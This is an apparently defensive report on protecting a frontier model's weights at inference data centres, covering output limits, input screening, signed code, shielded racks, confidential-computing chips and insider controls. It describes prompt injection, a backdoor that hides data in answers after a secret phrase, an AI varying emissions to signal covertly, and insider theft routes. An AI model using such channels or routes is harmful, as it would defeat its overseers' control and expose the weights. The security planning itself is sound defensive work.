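The content of the prompt is harder to control. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that the model may obey. If the model can run commands inside the enclave, that instruction might be enough to start a theft. If its tools are outside, as Lucid Computing proposes, the immediate result is at worst a bad answer or a harmful instruction to an outside tool, and the answer is still subject to the output cap.

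Prompts can also carry orders to a malicious program already in the enclave. The program might wait for a customer to type a particular phrase and then start hiding data in the answers to that account. A filter can't search for a phrase that only the attacker knows, so the operator has to find the program or check the answers for hidden data.

### Staging, screening and review

The staging area in the SL5 draft holds everything from outside that an AI model might take in. This includes training data, test questions, prompts, code, configuration files, images and audio. Automated tools screen all of it, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data and code for the facility's own systems. Material that fails screening goes into quarantine.

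People review material when the tools flag it, break down or give an unclear result. A company can have staff check everything in quarantine or only a sample large enough to show whether the tools are working. Reviewers are supposed to catch false alarms and notice new kinds of attack that the tools have missed, but they see only what reaches quarantine, which excludes any attack that passes the tools cleanly.

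This procedure suits a research company that brings in datasets in batches, but a public service receives too many requests for it. If the tools flagged one in a thousand of the hypothetical site's 50 million daily requests and a reviewer took two minutes over each, the site would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days, and customers would have to wait for their answers during the review. The tools would therefore have to handle almost every case without human review, with people checking a sample afterwards.

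Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. The two surveys they cite for this date from 2018, but they still list the problem among the three main open questions in their 2026 draft. They require staging and screening anyway, along with investment in detection research.

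As a sensible precaution, the company records which version of the screening tools examined each piece of data, so that it can screen old material again when the tools improve. It also keeps samples of the attacks it catches and uses them to improve the tools. A second screening could reveal poisoned training data months after it came in, but by then a model may have learned from it. The company would then have to decide whether to retrain the model or keep using one it no longer trusted.

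An inference-only facility doesn't bring in training data, but if someone poisoned the data at the training site, the effects arrive with the weights. Builders should therefore assume that some malicious inputs will get through, and choose the enclave's other controls accordingly.

### Signed code

A digital signature lets a machine check where a program came from and whether anyone has altered it. The person releasing the program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The machine computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one bit of the program has changed, the check fails and the machine does not run it.

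Thiergart and colleagues apply this rule to every program that runs on the enclave's AI chips, including the small routines that perform single mathematical operations. They also want the chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even when a server's administrator instructs them to install something else.

Malicious code can carry a valid signature. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows treated those parts as legitimate. A company that relies on signatures has to guard its signing key almost as carefully as the weights. Preferably, it keeps the key on an offline machine and requires two people to be present for each use. It also has to trust the chip manufacturer to protect the key that signs the chips' firmware, and it can't easily check whether the manufacturer does.

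The other way to get a valid signature is to slip harmful code past the reviewers. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes using the company's Claude model to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves time, but Thiergart and colleagues warn about code written to fool an AI reviewer. At least one person should therefore read all code that will run in the enclave. This is more practical if the enclave runs little software and the company rarely releases new versions.

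Programs that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one approved routine copies data from one part of memory to another, and a second sends part of the memory to the server. A thief who controls the server can run them in an order nobody intended and get the weights out of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest having the chip's firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or merging many small routines into a few large ones that engineers can check as a whole. It is not yet known whether either approach is practical for everyday AI work.

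### New weights, drives and spare parts

New weights are by far the largest input but also the easiest to verify, because the company made the file itself. The training site signs the file's fingerprint, and the enclave checks it on arrival. The company should use a file format that holds only numbers, since some common formats for weights can also carry code that runs when someone opens the file. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading new weights onto a trusted staging server and examining them there before they go into the cluster.

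The file can arrive through a diode or, as the SL5 draft requires, on an encrypted drive. If the key travels separately, someone who steals the drive in transit can't read it. This matters to a company with ten sites, because each new model requires ten deliveries and a drive could go missing on any of them.

Drives are much more dangerous when they leave the site than when they enter it. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and holds as much as the site's limiter would let through in 20 days. Unlike the training site, an inference site never has to send weights out, so the hypothetical sites can ban outgoing storage completely. Drives that bring in new weights stay in the enclave until staff destroy them.

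The same rule has to cover broken equipment. Suppliers often expect customers to return failed parts under warranty, and a failed storage drive may still hold readable data. The operator has to destroy such parts on site and forgo the warranty credit. The credit is small compared with the value of the weights, but the supply contract has to include this arrangement before the first drive fails.

Replacement parts can contain malicious firmware or extra circuits. Thiergart and colleagues call for inspecting them before first use and at intervals afterwards, using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. Parts need the same quarantine as data, so the site has to keep enough inspected spares that nobody is tempted to install an unchecked one during an outage.

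### Every path and its warning sign

The table covers one site of the hypothetical facility. Wherever possible, staff should look for the warning signs from outside the enclave, because a thief who controls the servers can falsify what they report. For example, a second byte counter on the gateway's side of the limiter gives a figure that he can't alter from inside. Decoys can also help. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, included fake model weights that would raise an alarm when anyone accessed them.

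The least reliable warning signs are those for prompts and outside data, where a successful attack may look like ordinary text.

| Path | Direction | Control | Sign that the control has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | Out | Hardware rate limiter that fails closed; recomputation of a sample | The outside counter exceeds the cap, or shows more data than the gateway delivered to customers |
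| Logs and performance data | Out | Short summaries in a fixed format, through the same limiter | The volume grows while customer traffic does not |
| Prompts and customers' documents | In | Conversion to a simple format at the gateway; automated screening; diode | A server crashes or starts an unexpected program after a particular request |
| Test questions and other outside data | In | Staging area, screening and human review | Newer screening tools flag data that staff have already admitted |
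| Software and firmware | In | Testing, review and signing; one-way transfer from the staging area | A machine runs code that is not on the approved list, or the signing log shows a use that nobody can explain |
| New weights | In | Signed fingerprint; diode or encrypted drive | The fingerprint does not match, or the model answers a fixed set of test questions differently from the training site's copy |
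| Management network | Both | No connection beyond the enclave | An inspector finds an extra cable, or an administrator can log in from outside |
| Suppliers' maintenance links | Both | None to machines in the enclave; escorted visits instead | A machine tries to contact its manufacturer |
| Backups | Out | No backup software in the enclave | A copy of the weights turns up that is not in the inventory |
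| Links to other enclaves | Both | No network connection; drives or diodes for new weights | A machine responds to a message from another site |
| Power, cooling and fire systems | Both | Separate control networks | A building controller can reach a server |
| Drives and other storage | Both | Numbered and encrypted on the way in; destroyed on site | The count is wrong, or a seal is broken |
| Replacement parts | In | Quarantine and inspection | A part differs from the reference sample in weight, X-ray image or electrical behaviour |
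| Failed parts | Out | Destruction on site | A part is missing from the destruction record |
| Staff and visitors | Both | Searches; no personal devices; two people present | A detector finds a device, or someone is alone in the enclave |
| Radio, sound and power-line signals | Out | Shielding and filtered power | Instruments outside the walls pick up a signal that changes with the servers' work |

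## Building the rooms, racks and chips

The building has to stop attackers from walking up to a server and attaching a device to it, or picking up its radio emissions from the car park, because a limiter on the enclave's only data cable prevents neither. The chips should protect the weights from anyone who gets near the machines anyway.

### From the fence to the server room

Thiergart and colleagues base the sealed rooms in their draft, called Red Zones, on parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), a standard used by the US intelligence agencies. A company concerned only about theft of weights and keys needs less of the standard than one also concerned about sabotage, theft of research ideas or an AI model acting on its own. Thiergart and colleagues do not list which clauses apply in each case, and they suggest that SL5 may need an updated directive written for AI data centres.

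The outer layers are fences, controlled building entrances and restricted areas around the sealed rooms. They mainly increase the chance that someone notices an intruder before he reaches the rooms. A builder has to consider them when choosing the site, because a rented floor in a shared building has no fence and may share a wall with strangers.

The walls, floor and ceiling of the sealed room form one continuous barrier. In many offices, the wall stops at the suspended ceiling, and a burglar can climb over it. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires one, in which case the window must not open and must block radio waves and light. Ducts, pipes and power cables must not leave gaps where they pass through the barrier, and the walls must muffle speech well enough that nobody outside can follow a conversation.

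Every entrance and exit is a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so the second door stays locked until the first has closed. Between the doors, people prove their identity by more than one method, and sensors check that nobody has followed them in. At least one vestibule should be large enough for a server rack on a trolley, so that staff don't prop both doors open for deliveries.

Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. The draft doesn't specify which limit applies to a rack of running servers. A rack is not an approved container, so a builder should plan for 5 minutes. Each of the ten hypothetical sites would then need a team of guards close by at all hours. An intruder could still pull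 a drive out of a server in 5 minutes, so the builder should encrypt the weights on every drive.

Thiergart and colleagues require cables that carry enclave traffic out of the sealed room to run through hardened conduit or lines with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. The intelligence agencies require this only for unencrypted traffic. A site could keep these cables short by putting the public gateway just outside the sealed room.

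Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the room meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The doubt is reasonable, since either person works for the company that paid for the building and wants to open it. A report from an outside inspector with experience of government rooms would be more convincing, even without official standing.

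### Shielding

All electronics leak a little information, because the weak radio waves a chip gives off and the power it draws can vary with the data it is handling. IAPS says defenders neglect attacks that measure these signals, and judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against them. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages.

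A leak would have to be fairly fast to carry the weights, running at about 51 kilobits per second day and night to send the 200-gigabyte compressed file within a year. An encryption key is much smaller, so a leak of one bit per second would give away a 256-bit key in just over four minutes. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Because the output cap relies on the weights being large, it does not protect the keys, which are therefore the strongest reason to pay for shielding.

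The draft asks for radio shielding around the room and dedicated power equipment that hides changes in the machines' consumption.

Machines in the weight enclave that process the protected models also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels at every frequency from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power and reduces the strength of its radio field by a factor of 100,000. Since field strength in open air is roughly inversely proportional to distance, a receiver that could pick up signals from an unshielded rack a kilometre away would have to come within about a centimetre of a shielded one. The rule is only approximate at such short distances, but it gives an idea of the scale.

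Such racks are already on sale, at least for part of the frequency range. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026), a product datasheet, advertises up to 100 decibels of shielding at 10 gigahertz in a full-height rack that can hold 1,361 kilograms. A buyer would also need test results for the lowest frequencies, because low-frequency magnetic fields pass easily through thin metal. The rack has an optional fan tray, but a full rack of current AI chips can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat and needs liquid cooling. Every pipe, cable and door seam is a possible gap in the shield, and door seals wear out, so staff have to retest the shielding regularly.

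Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full specification or a weaker one, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The number of racks is a smaller problem for the hypothetical facility. Three 72-chip racks should be enough for one site's output, so the enclave might fit in one modest room even with spares and a verification server.

### Following the weights into a chip

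The weights arrive at the site encrypted and stay encrypted on its drives. They have to be decrypted before the model can run, because computing on encrypted numbers is still far too slow for large models. With confidential computing, they are decrypted inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators.

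elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack explainer, notes that this was one of two measures on which RAND's experts were in "overwhelming agreement". From SL4 upwards, RAND wants the TEE to resist physical attack and to be the only place where the key to the weights ever exists. The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

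Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the AI developer, describes how to run a model this way. Its threat model gives the attacker control of every machine and network outside the TEE. In the strongest version the TEE is in the AI chip itself. With some details from the SL5 draft added, the weights take the following route:

1. The chip starts up. Its root of trust, a small protected circuit containing a key from the factory, checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and records a fingerprint of what has loaded.
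2. The chip creates a fresh pair of keys. It puts the public key and the fingerprints into an attestation document and signs the document.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the chip's public key and sends it to the chip.
4. The server's main processor, or CPU, passes the encrypted weights to the chip without being able to read them.
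5. The chip shuts the CPU out of the relevant memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model.
6. The chip encrypts each answer before it gives the CPU access to the memory that holds it.

A 2-terabyte model is too large for one chip, so several chips each hold part of the weights and constantly exchange intermediate results. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to authenticate each other before encrypting everything that passes between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover these links in their paper, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to run a frontier model.

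Whoever controls the key server can decrypt the weights. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account can change the access rules to let himself in. A server the company builds itself avoids this risk but is hard to build well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's rule effectively requires a key service that runs inside a TEE. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would lose the key if it were switched off. A power cut at one of the hypothetical sites might then require the weights to be delivered again, encrypted under a new key, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

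The key server can also stay disconnected except when a chip needs to load the weights. This would suit an inference site well, because its chips load a model only when they restart or when a new version arrives.

Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still be harmful. People have to audit its source code and then confirm that the running version came from that source. The most reliable way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which two teams compile the program separately and check that they get identical files. The company must also remove old versions from the approved list when it finds flaws in them. Otherwise, a thief can load a flawed version, pass attestation and use the flaw to get at the weights.

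### Where current chips fall short

NVIDIA sells most of the AI chips that support confidential computing. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists support on three generations of chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. However, Thiergart and colleagues found that on Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's CPU, not on the AI chip alone.

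*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that the feature needs a CPU with Intel's or AMD's version of confidential computing. NVIDIA explains on its developer site that the keys for decrypting a model can be sent to a protected virtual machine on the CPU once the CPU and the AI chip have both passed attestation. The CPU therefore handles secrets that the route above would keep on the AI chip, so a flaw in the CPU could expose the weights even if the AI chip had no flaws.

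The draft's criticism that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is slightly overstated for NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to interrupt the service. One of their stated goals is to prevent a device inserted between processors, or between a processor and its memory, from leaking data. But they rely on Intel's and AMD's protections for data in the CPU's memory.

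In 2025, academic researchers defeated those protections on processors from both companies by placing a small circuit board between a server's CPU and its memory. The parts cost from tens of dollars to about $1,000. Some teams extracted the secret keys that a processor uses for attestation. A thief with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass as a genuine one and request the weights from the key server. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require this kind of physical access.

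NVIDIA's system thus depends on a protection that the CPU makers do not promise against someone who can open the server. This is a serious risk for a company that rents machines in a building it does not control. The risk is smaller in a sealed room, where walls, alarms and a rule that staff work in pairs keep strangers away from the memory slots. Even there, an attack could still come from the technicians who repair the servers or from anyone who handled them before delivery.

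Other gaps vary by chip generation. Hopper chips use access controls to guard their memory, but they don't encrypt its contents while the model runs or the data that travels between chips. Blackwell chips encrypt the data sent between them, but the August 2025 white paper describes this protection for groups of up to eight chips. In a group of eight, each chip would have to hold 250 gigabytes of the hypothetical model, which is more than fits on a standard B200, a widely used Blackwell chip. The operator would have to compress the model, choose a Blackwell chip with more memory or wait for equipment that protects larger groups. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA has designed confidential computing into every component of the newer Rubin racks.

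Chips from other manufacturers were further behind when elsiejang1 surveyed the public documents. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that its own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing. Amazon's Trainium chips had no comparable memory encryption, and AMD's AI chips relied on a protected link to the CPU. Anthropic uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so if it ran the same model on all three, a thief could target the chips with the weakest protection.

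Outsiders also have difficulty checking NVIDIA's claims. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the system's only open-source component is part of the driver software. The researchers experimented with that part and had to speculate about some of the others. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, another academic study, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to NVIDIA.

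A better design seems possible. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research project in which the AI chip controls its own memory and the CPU does not have to be trusted. They also want chips to detect tampering, including around the cores and memory where data is unencrypted, and perhaps to erase their secrets in response. Buyers today have to make up for these missing features with a more secure room and closer supervision.

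### Checking what arrives

A data centre's walls don't protect it from a device hidden in the equipment it installs. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. It considers parts made in China especially risky, but parts from elsewhere may also be unsafe.

Much of the work happens before anything is delivered. Thiergart and colleagues follow NIST's guidance on supply chains, under which the company keeps an inventory of its suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do. Contracts must extend the security requirements to subcontractors, and the checks must reach suppliers four or five steps down the chain. People who develop critical parts also need screening. The American government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only if they are working on government contracts.

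When AI chips arrive, the company tests a sample to see whether their security features work. Testers try to read protected memory from the CPU, check that the attestation documents are valid and try to load unsigned firmware. These tests are good at revealing a broken security feature, but much less likely to reveal a hidden feature that stays inactive until it receives a secret command.

Testing a random sample of chips can miss tampering if only a few have been altered. Suppose a hypothetical site receives 216 chips, enough for three racks, and tests 20 at random. The sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one altered chip if somebody has altered a tenth of them, but only a 9% chance if they have altered just one. A spy who needs only one way in would alter as few chips as possible, so a site this small should run the non-destructive tests on every chip and take a few apart.

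Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. An X-ray is unlikely to reveal a few altered transistors among the roughly 200 billion in a Blackwell chip. The company can make it harder to target the enclave's chips by ordering them as part of a larger purchase and picking them at random on arrival. An output limiter from a different manufacturer would still slow down any theft that a modified chip made possible.

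### What cannot wait

A chip's hardware security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the manufacturer sends the finished design to the factory. Software updates can fix some mistakes afterwards, but they can't add a missing circuit. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell companies to negotiate for the features while the chip is still being designed and to write them into the purchase contract.

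According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began researching confidential computing for its AI chips around 2019 because one customer had asked for it. NVIDIA shipped the first chips with the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. If a chip that does not depend on the CPU took as long, a company that first asked for one in late 2026 would get it in 2030 or 2031, too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Manufacturers may already be working on such chips, and companies that commission their own may be able to get them sooner. Thiergart and colleagues still list the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

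The building is easier because the company controls it, but some choices are expensive to reverse. The table lists the main items by how late a builder can leave them. The draft supports the broad division between long-lead items and the rest, but the more detailed order is engineering judgement.

| Item | Latest sensible time to decide | If the builder leaves it too late |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust, memory isolation, encrypted links and tamper protection in the chip | Before tapeout, years before delivery | The company has to wait for another generation of chips |
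| Space for fences and controlled areas | When choosing the site | The company may have to move |
| Continuous walls, room shielding and filtered power | Before construction | Workers have to strip and rebuild the room |
| Floor strength and cooling for shielded racks | Before construction | The racks may be too heavy or overheat |
| Routes for protected cables | Before construction | Workers have to open up floors or dig trenches |
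| Suppliers' duties on inspection, screening and firmware | Before the first order | The company depends on the supplier's goodwill |
| Shielded racks | Before the servers go in | Staff can add them one at a time if there is enough space and cooling |
| Door sensors and alarms | Before the weights arrive | Staff can usually add or replace them |
| Key server, approved list and the program in the TEE | Before the weights arrive | Staff can change them later, with new audits and signatures |

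The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be long enough to install racks, alarms and software in a room that is ready, but it isn't long enough to build one, so a company that wants this option has to pay for the room before knowing whether it will be needed. The room should also have spare power and cooling, because the chips the company is waiting for will probably need more of both.

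## Limiting what any one insider can do

Sealed rooms and well-designed chips keep strangers away from the weights, but the site still needs people who can open the doors, repair the servers and install new software. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or blackmail any of them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a private company has limited means of spotting compromised staff, so they want to ensure that no one can take the weights without help.

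The table lists what someone in each of seven jobs could do at a data centre without these controls. Most of the controls come from the draft, but matching them to jobs takes judgement.

| Role | What the person could do alone | Control that removes the power |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Copy the weights, turn off alarms and delete the logs | Memory closed to administrators; two approvals for sensitive commands; logs on machines that other people run |
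| Software engineer | Slip a harmful routine into code that runs beside the weights | Review by a second person; a signing key that takes two people to use |
| Researcher | Open a session beside the weights and save them to a file | No interactive coding in the enclave |
| Hardware technician | Pull out a drive, or attach a device that reads a server's memory | Encrypted drives; an escort; a search on the way out |
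| Guard | Let an accomplice in, or let a drive out | Doors that check identity themselves; two guards at each search; no login to any server |
| Supplier | Deliver doctored parts, or get in through a maintenance link | Inspection on arrival; no remote link to the enclave; escorted visits |
| Executive | Order staff to make an exception | No personal access; the same two approvals as everyone else |

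The executive is probably the hardest insider to restrain. If both approvers work for him, he may in effect be making the decision alone. They should report to different managers, and the company should promise in writing that either can refuse without being punished.

The draft also counts a misbehaving AI model as an insider, but has no measures specific to it.

### Two approvals and a split key

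With dual authorization, a system carries out a sensitive command only after two authorised people approve it. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose the commands, but emphasise those that affect the weights and the keys that protect them. At least one approver for any operation on the weights must be a custodian, the highest of the draft's five staff levels. The hypothetical site would need two approvals to release the key to the weights, add a program to the approved list or change the output cap. One person should be able to disconnect the site, because finding a second approver would give a thief more time.

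The second approver needs a separate device, because an intruder who controls the first person's computer could display a harmless command and send a different one. Requests must also be rare enough that approvers keep reading them closely, as Anthropic's experience with AI agents' commands suggests.

An administrator may be able to tamper with software that counts approvals. The draft therefore suggests split knowledge, in which nobody holds the whole key. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, treats the key as a number s and hides it in a straight line:

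y = s + a × x

Here a is a random number, and each custodian gets one point on the line. If s is 7 and a is 3, the first custodian gets the point (1, 10) and the second gets (2, 13). One point reveals nothing about s, because a line through that point can cross the vertical axis at any value. Two points determine the line, which crosses the axis at s, or 7. To require three people, the company uses a curve with one more random term, y = s + a × x + b × x². Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.

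If five custodians each hold one share of a key and any three shares can rebuild it, the company can still recover the key after losing two shares, while a spy has to recruit three custodians. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so it needs memory that its administrators cannot read.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people have access and each has an independent 1% chance of working for an adversary. The chance that the group includes at least one spy is 18%, but the chance of at least two is 1.7% and of at least three is 0.1%. The real benefit of requiring two or three people to act together is smaller than these figures suggest, because recruitment isn't independent. The first recruit can tell his handlers which colleagues are in debt or angry with their manager.

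### Code, escorts and logs

The ban on interactive coding in the enclave stops a researcher or engineer from running a program beside the weights before anyone else has seen it. The ban only works if reviewers read the code. If two friends approve each other's code without reading it, either of them can still run a program that nobody else has checked.

Only custodians may enter the sealed rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one level down and visiting suppliers, must have a custodian with them throughout, and the site logs what they do. The escort has to understand the work, because a custodian who has never repaired a server would struggle to tell a new memory module from a device that reads memory when someone is fitting it.

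Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper-evident logs of the checks on which code the chips are running, and the same technique suits the site's other logs. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator who controls the log machine could still rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. To prevent this, the machine can send its latest fingerprint every few minutes to a computer that another team runs. This uses almost none of the output cap, because a fingerprint is typically 32 bytes. The log can't stop a theft, and it helps only if someone outside the administrator's team reads it.

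### Five levels of trust

The SL5 Task Force's draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it has to the protected models and critical systems. The company reviews each position every year and whenever its duties change significantly. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations | Rescreening |
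|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 | More often as the level rises |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | More than for SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | More often as the level rises |
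| SenL-4 | Form plus verified interviews with the person and their references | More than for SenL-3 | Notify the company of travel; accept dual authorization | More often as the level rises |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of what they do on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

The form is modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for American security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers. It also rescreens people when they move to a higher level or when monitoring turns up something worrying.

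The draft's insider threat programme brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff. Each group may hold only part of the evidence. For example, human resources might know that someone is in a bitter dispute over pay, while the information security team sees the same person logging in at 3 a.m. If the combined evidence is worrying enough, the company suspends the person's access.

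### One administrator, then two colluding staff

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited an administrator at one of the hypothetical sites. He can't log in from home because the management network doesn't extend outside the enclave. He has to go to the sealed room, where he can't work without a second authorised person.

Suppose an insider tries to steal the weights. He waits for a scheduled job and goes in with a custodian. At the console he copies the 2-terabyte file, but the copy is encrypted, and the key server sends the decryption key only to a chip running an approved program. He submits his own program for approval, and the custodian, who doesn't recognise it, refuses. The chips also reject the program because it has no valid signature, and he can't read the weights in the chips' memory while the model runs.

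He could still send out the encrypted copy and hope to get the key later. Encrypted data doesn't compress, so he can't shrink the file tenfold first. At the site's cap of 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 20 days and leave no capacity for customers. Carrying it out on a drive would be faster, but he would have to hide the drive from the custodian and then from the guards who search him. The log has recorded his attempts, and he can't erase the entries unnoticed.

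Suppose an insider is working with a custodian. The two can be in the room together, and between them they can approve his program. If they could also sign it, they could run it and decrypt the weights. The site should therefore give code signing to a different team and require three shares to release the key outside the normal process. The pair would then need a third person's help or a flaw in the equipment.

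A hardware technician may be a better partner for the administrator. If both are custodians, they can open a server without anyone else present. With current chips, they could try the circuit-board attacks of 2025 on the server's main processor and, if these worked, make the key server release the key to a machine they control. After decrypting the weights and shrinking them to 200 gigabytes, they could send them out in 2 days at the full cap or carry them out on one drive that the guards missed. Two well-placed insiders could therefore plausibly succeed even if each of the draft's staffing rules worked as intended.

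The site can make this harder by requiring a third person from another team to be present whenever anyone opens a server, and by fitting switches that alert guards outside. It can also assign partners at random. Two spies among 20 custodians form one of 190 possible pairs, so if staff open servers once a week, the spies will wait an average of 190 weeks to be paired. With only ten custodians, the average wait is 45 weeks. NIST's text on dual authorization recommends rotating the duties to make collusion harder. Only tests with simulated insiders can show whether a bored partner on a night shift would notice anything wrong.

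### The Google engineer

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, produced an unusually detailed public record of insider theft at an AI company, though he took documents and not weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and began founding his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

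In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

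Some of the controls would have applied directly. An isolated network has no route to a personal cloud account. The draft's rules on foreign contacts, second jobs and travel would have covered his activities in China, although he might have broken them too. Prosecutors said he never told Google about his two Chinese companies, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also said that while he was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. A door that also required a fingerprint would have prevented this.

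Other controls would have done little. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 10 megabytes, which the hypothetical site's output limiter would let through in about nine seconds. Requiring two people to approve every document an engineer opens isn't practical. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the defence argued many of the files were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury convicted him anyway, but a company worried about theft would want fewer people to have access. RAND notes that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes access hard to limit.

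The draft's rescreening schedule could have missed Ding's thefts. His uploads lasted about a year, so even at the highest level, someone screened just before they began would not have been due for another check until after they ended. Screening when Google hired him in 2019 would very likely not have revealed the plan either, since prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, while a Chinese company was courting him. Continuous monitoring would have had a better chance of detecting the thefts.

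### Whether a company can vet its own staff

Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but one of their three main open questions is whether private vetting is enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of a later web edition of the draft, sets out two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to trust. The Task Force says this gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws. The other is the private system of five levels, which companies can introduce on their own, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

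The main argument for government vetting is that the government has information employers lack. An employer can confirm that an applicant has a degree and no criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether one of the applicant's references works for a foreign service. A state that spends years preparing an agent will make sure that the ordinary records look clean. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job.

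Government clearances have also failed badly. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI held high-level clearances while they sold secrets to Moscow for years. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, held a clearance when he copied a large number of National Security Agency documents. The agency responded with a two-person rule for administrators, which suggests it didn't expect better vetting to solve the problem.

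The benefit of better vetting depends on how many people a thief has to recruit. In the example of 20 people, suppose government checks would halve each person's chance of being a spy, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one spy would fall by about half, from 18% to just under 10%, while the chance of at least three would fall by a factor of more than seven. Better vetting therefore reduces risk by the largest proportion at a site that already splits its powers well, although the risk there is already small. A site where one person can still take the weights needs to fix that first, whoever vets its staff.

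A government role in vetting has attracted some political interest. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reports that the Intelligence Authorization Act requires an AI security playbook that covers insider threats. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its main parts. Neither gives companies access to government vetting now, so a company that wants to open a site soon has to begin with private vetting. It would also have to consider whether it wants the government to decide who may handle its weights, which would add protection but also give the state influence over the company.

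### Privacy, hiring and the pace of research

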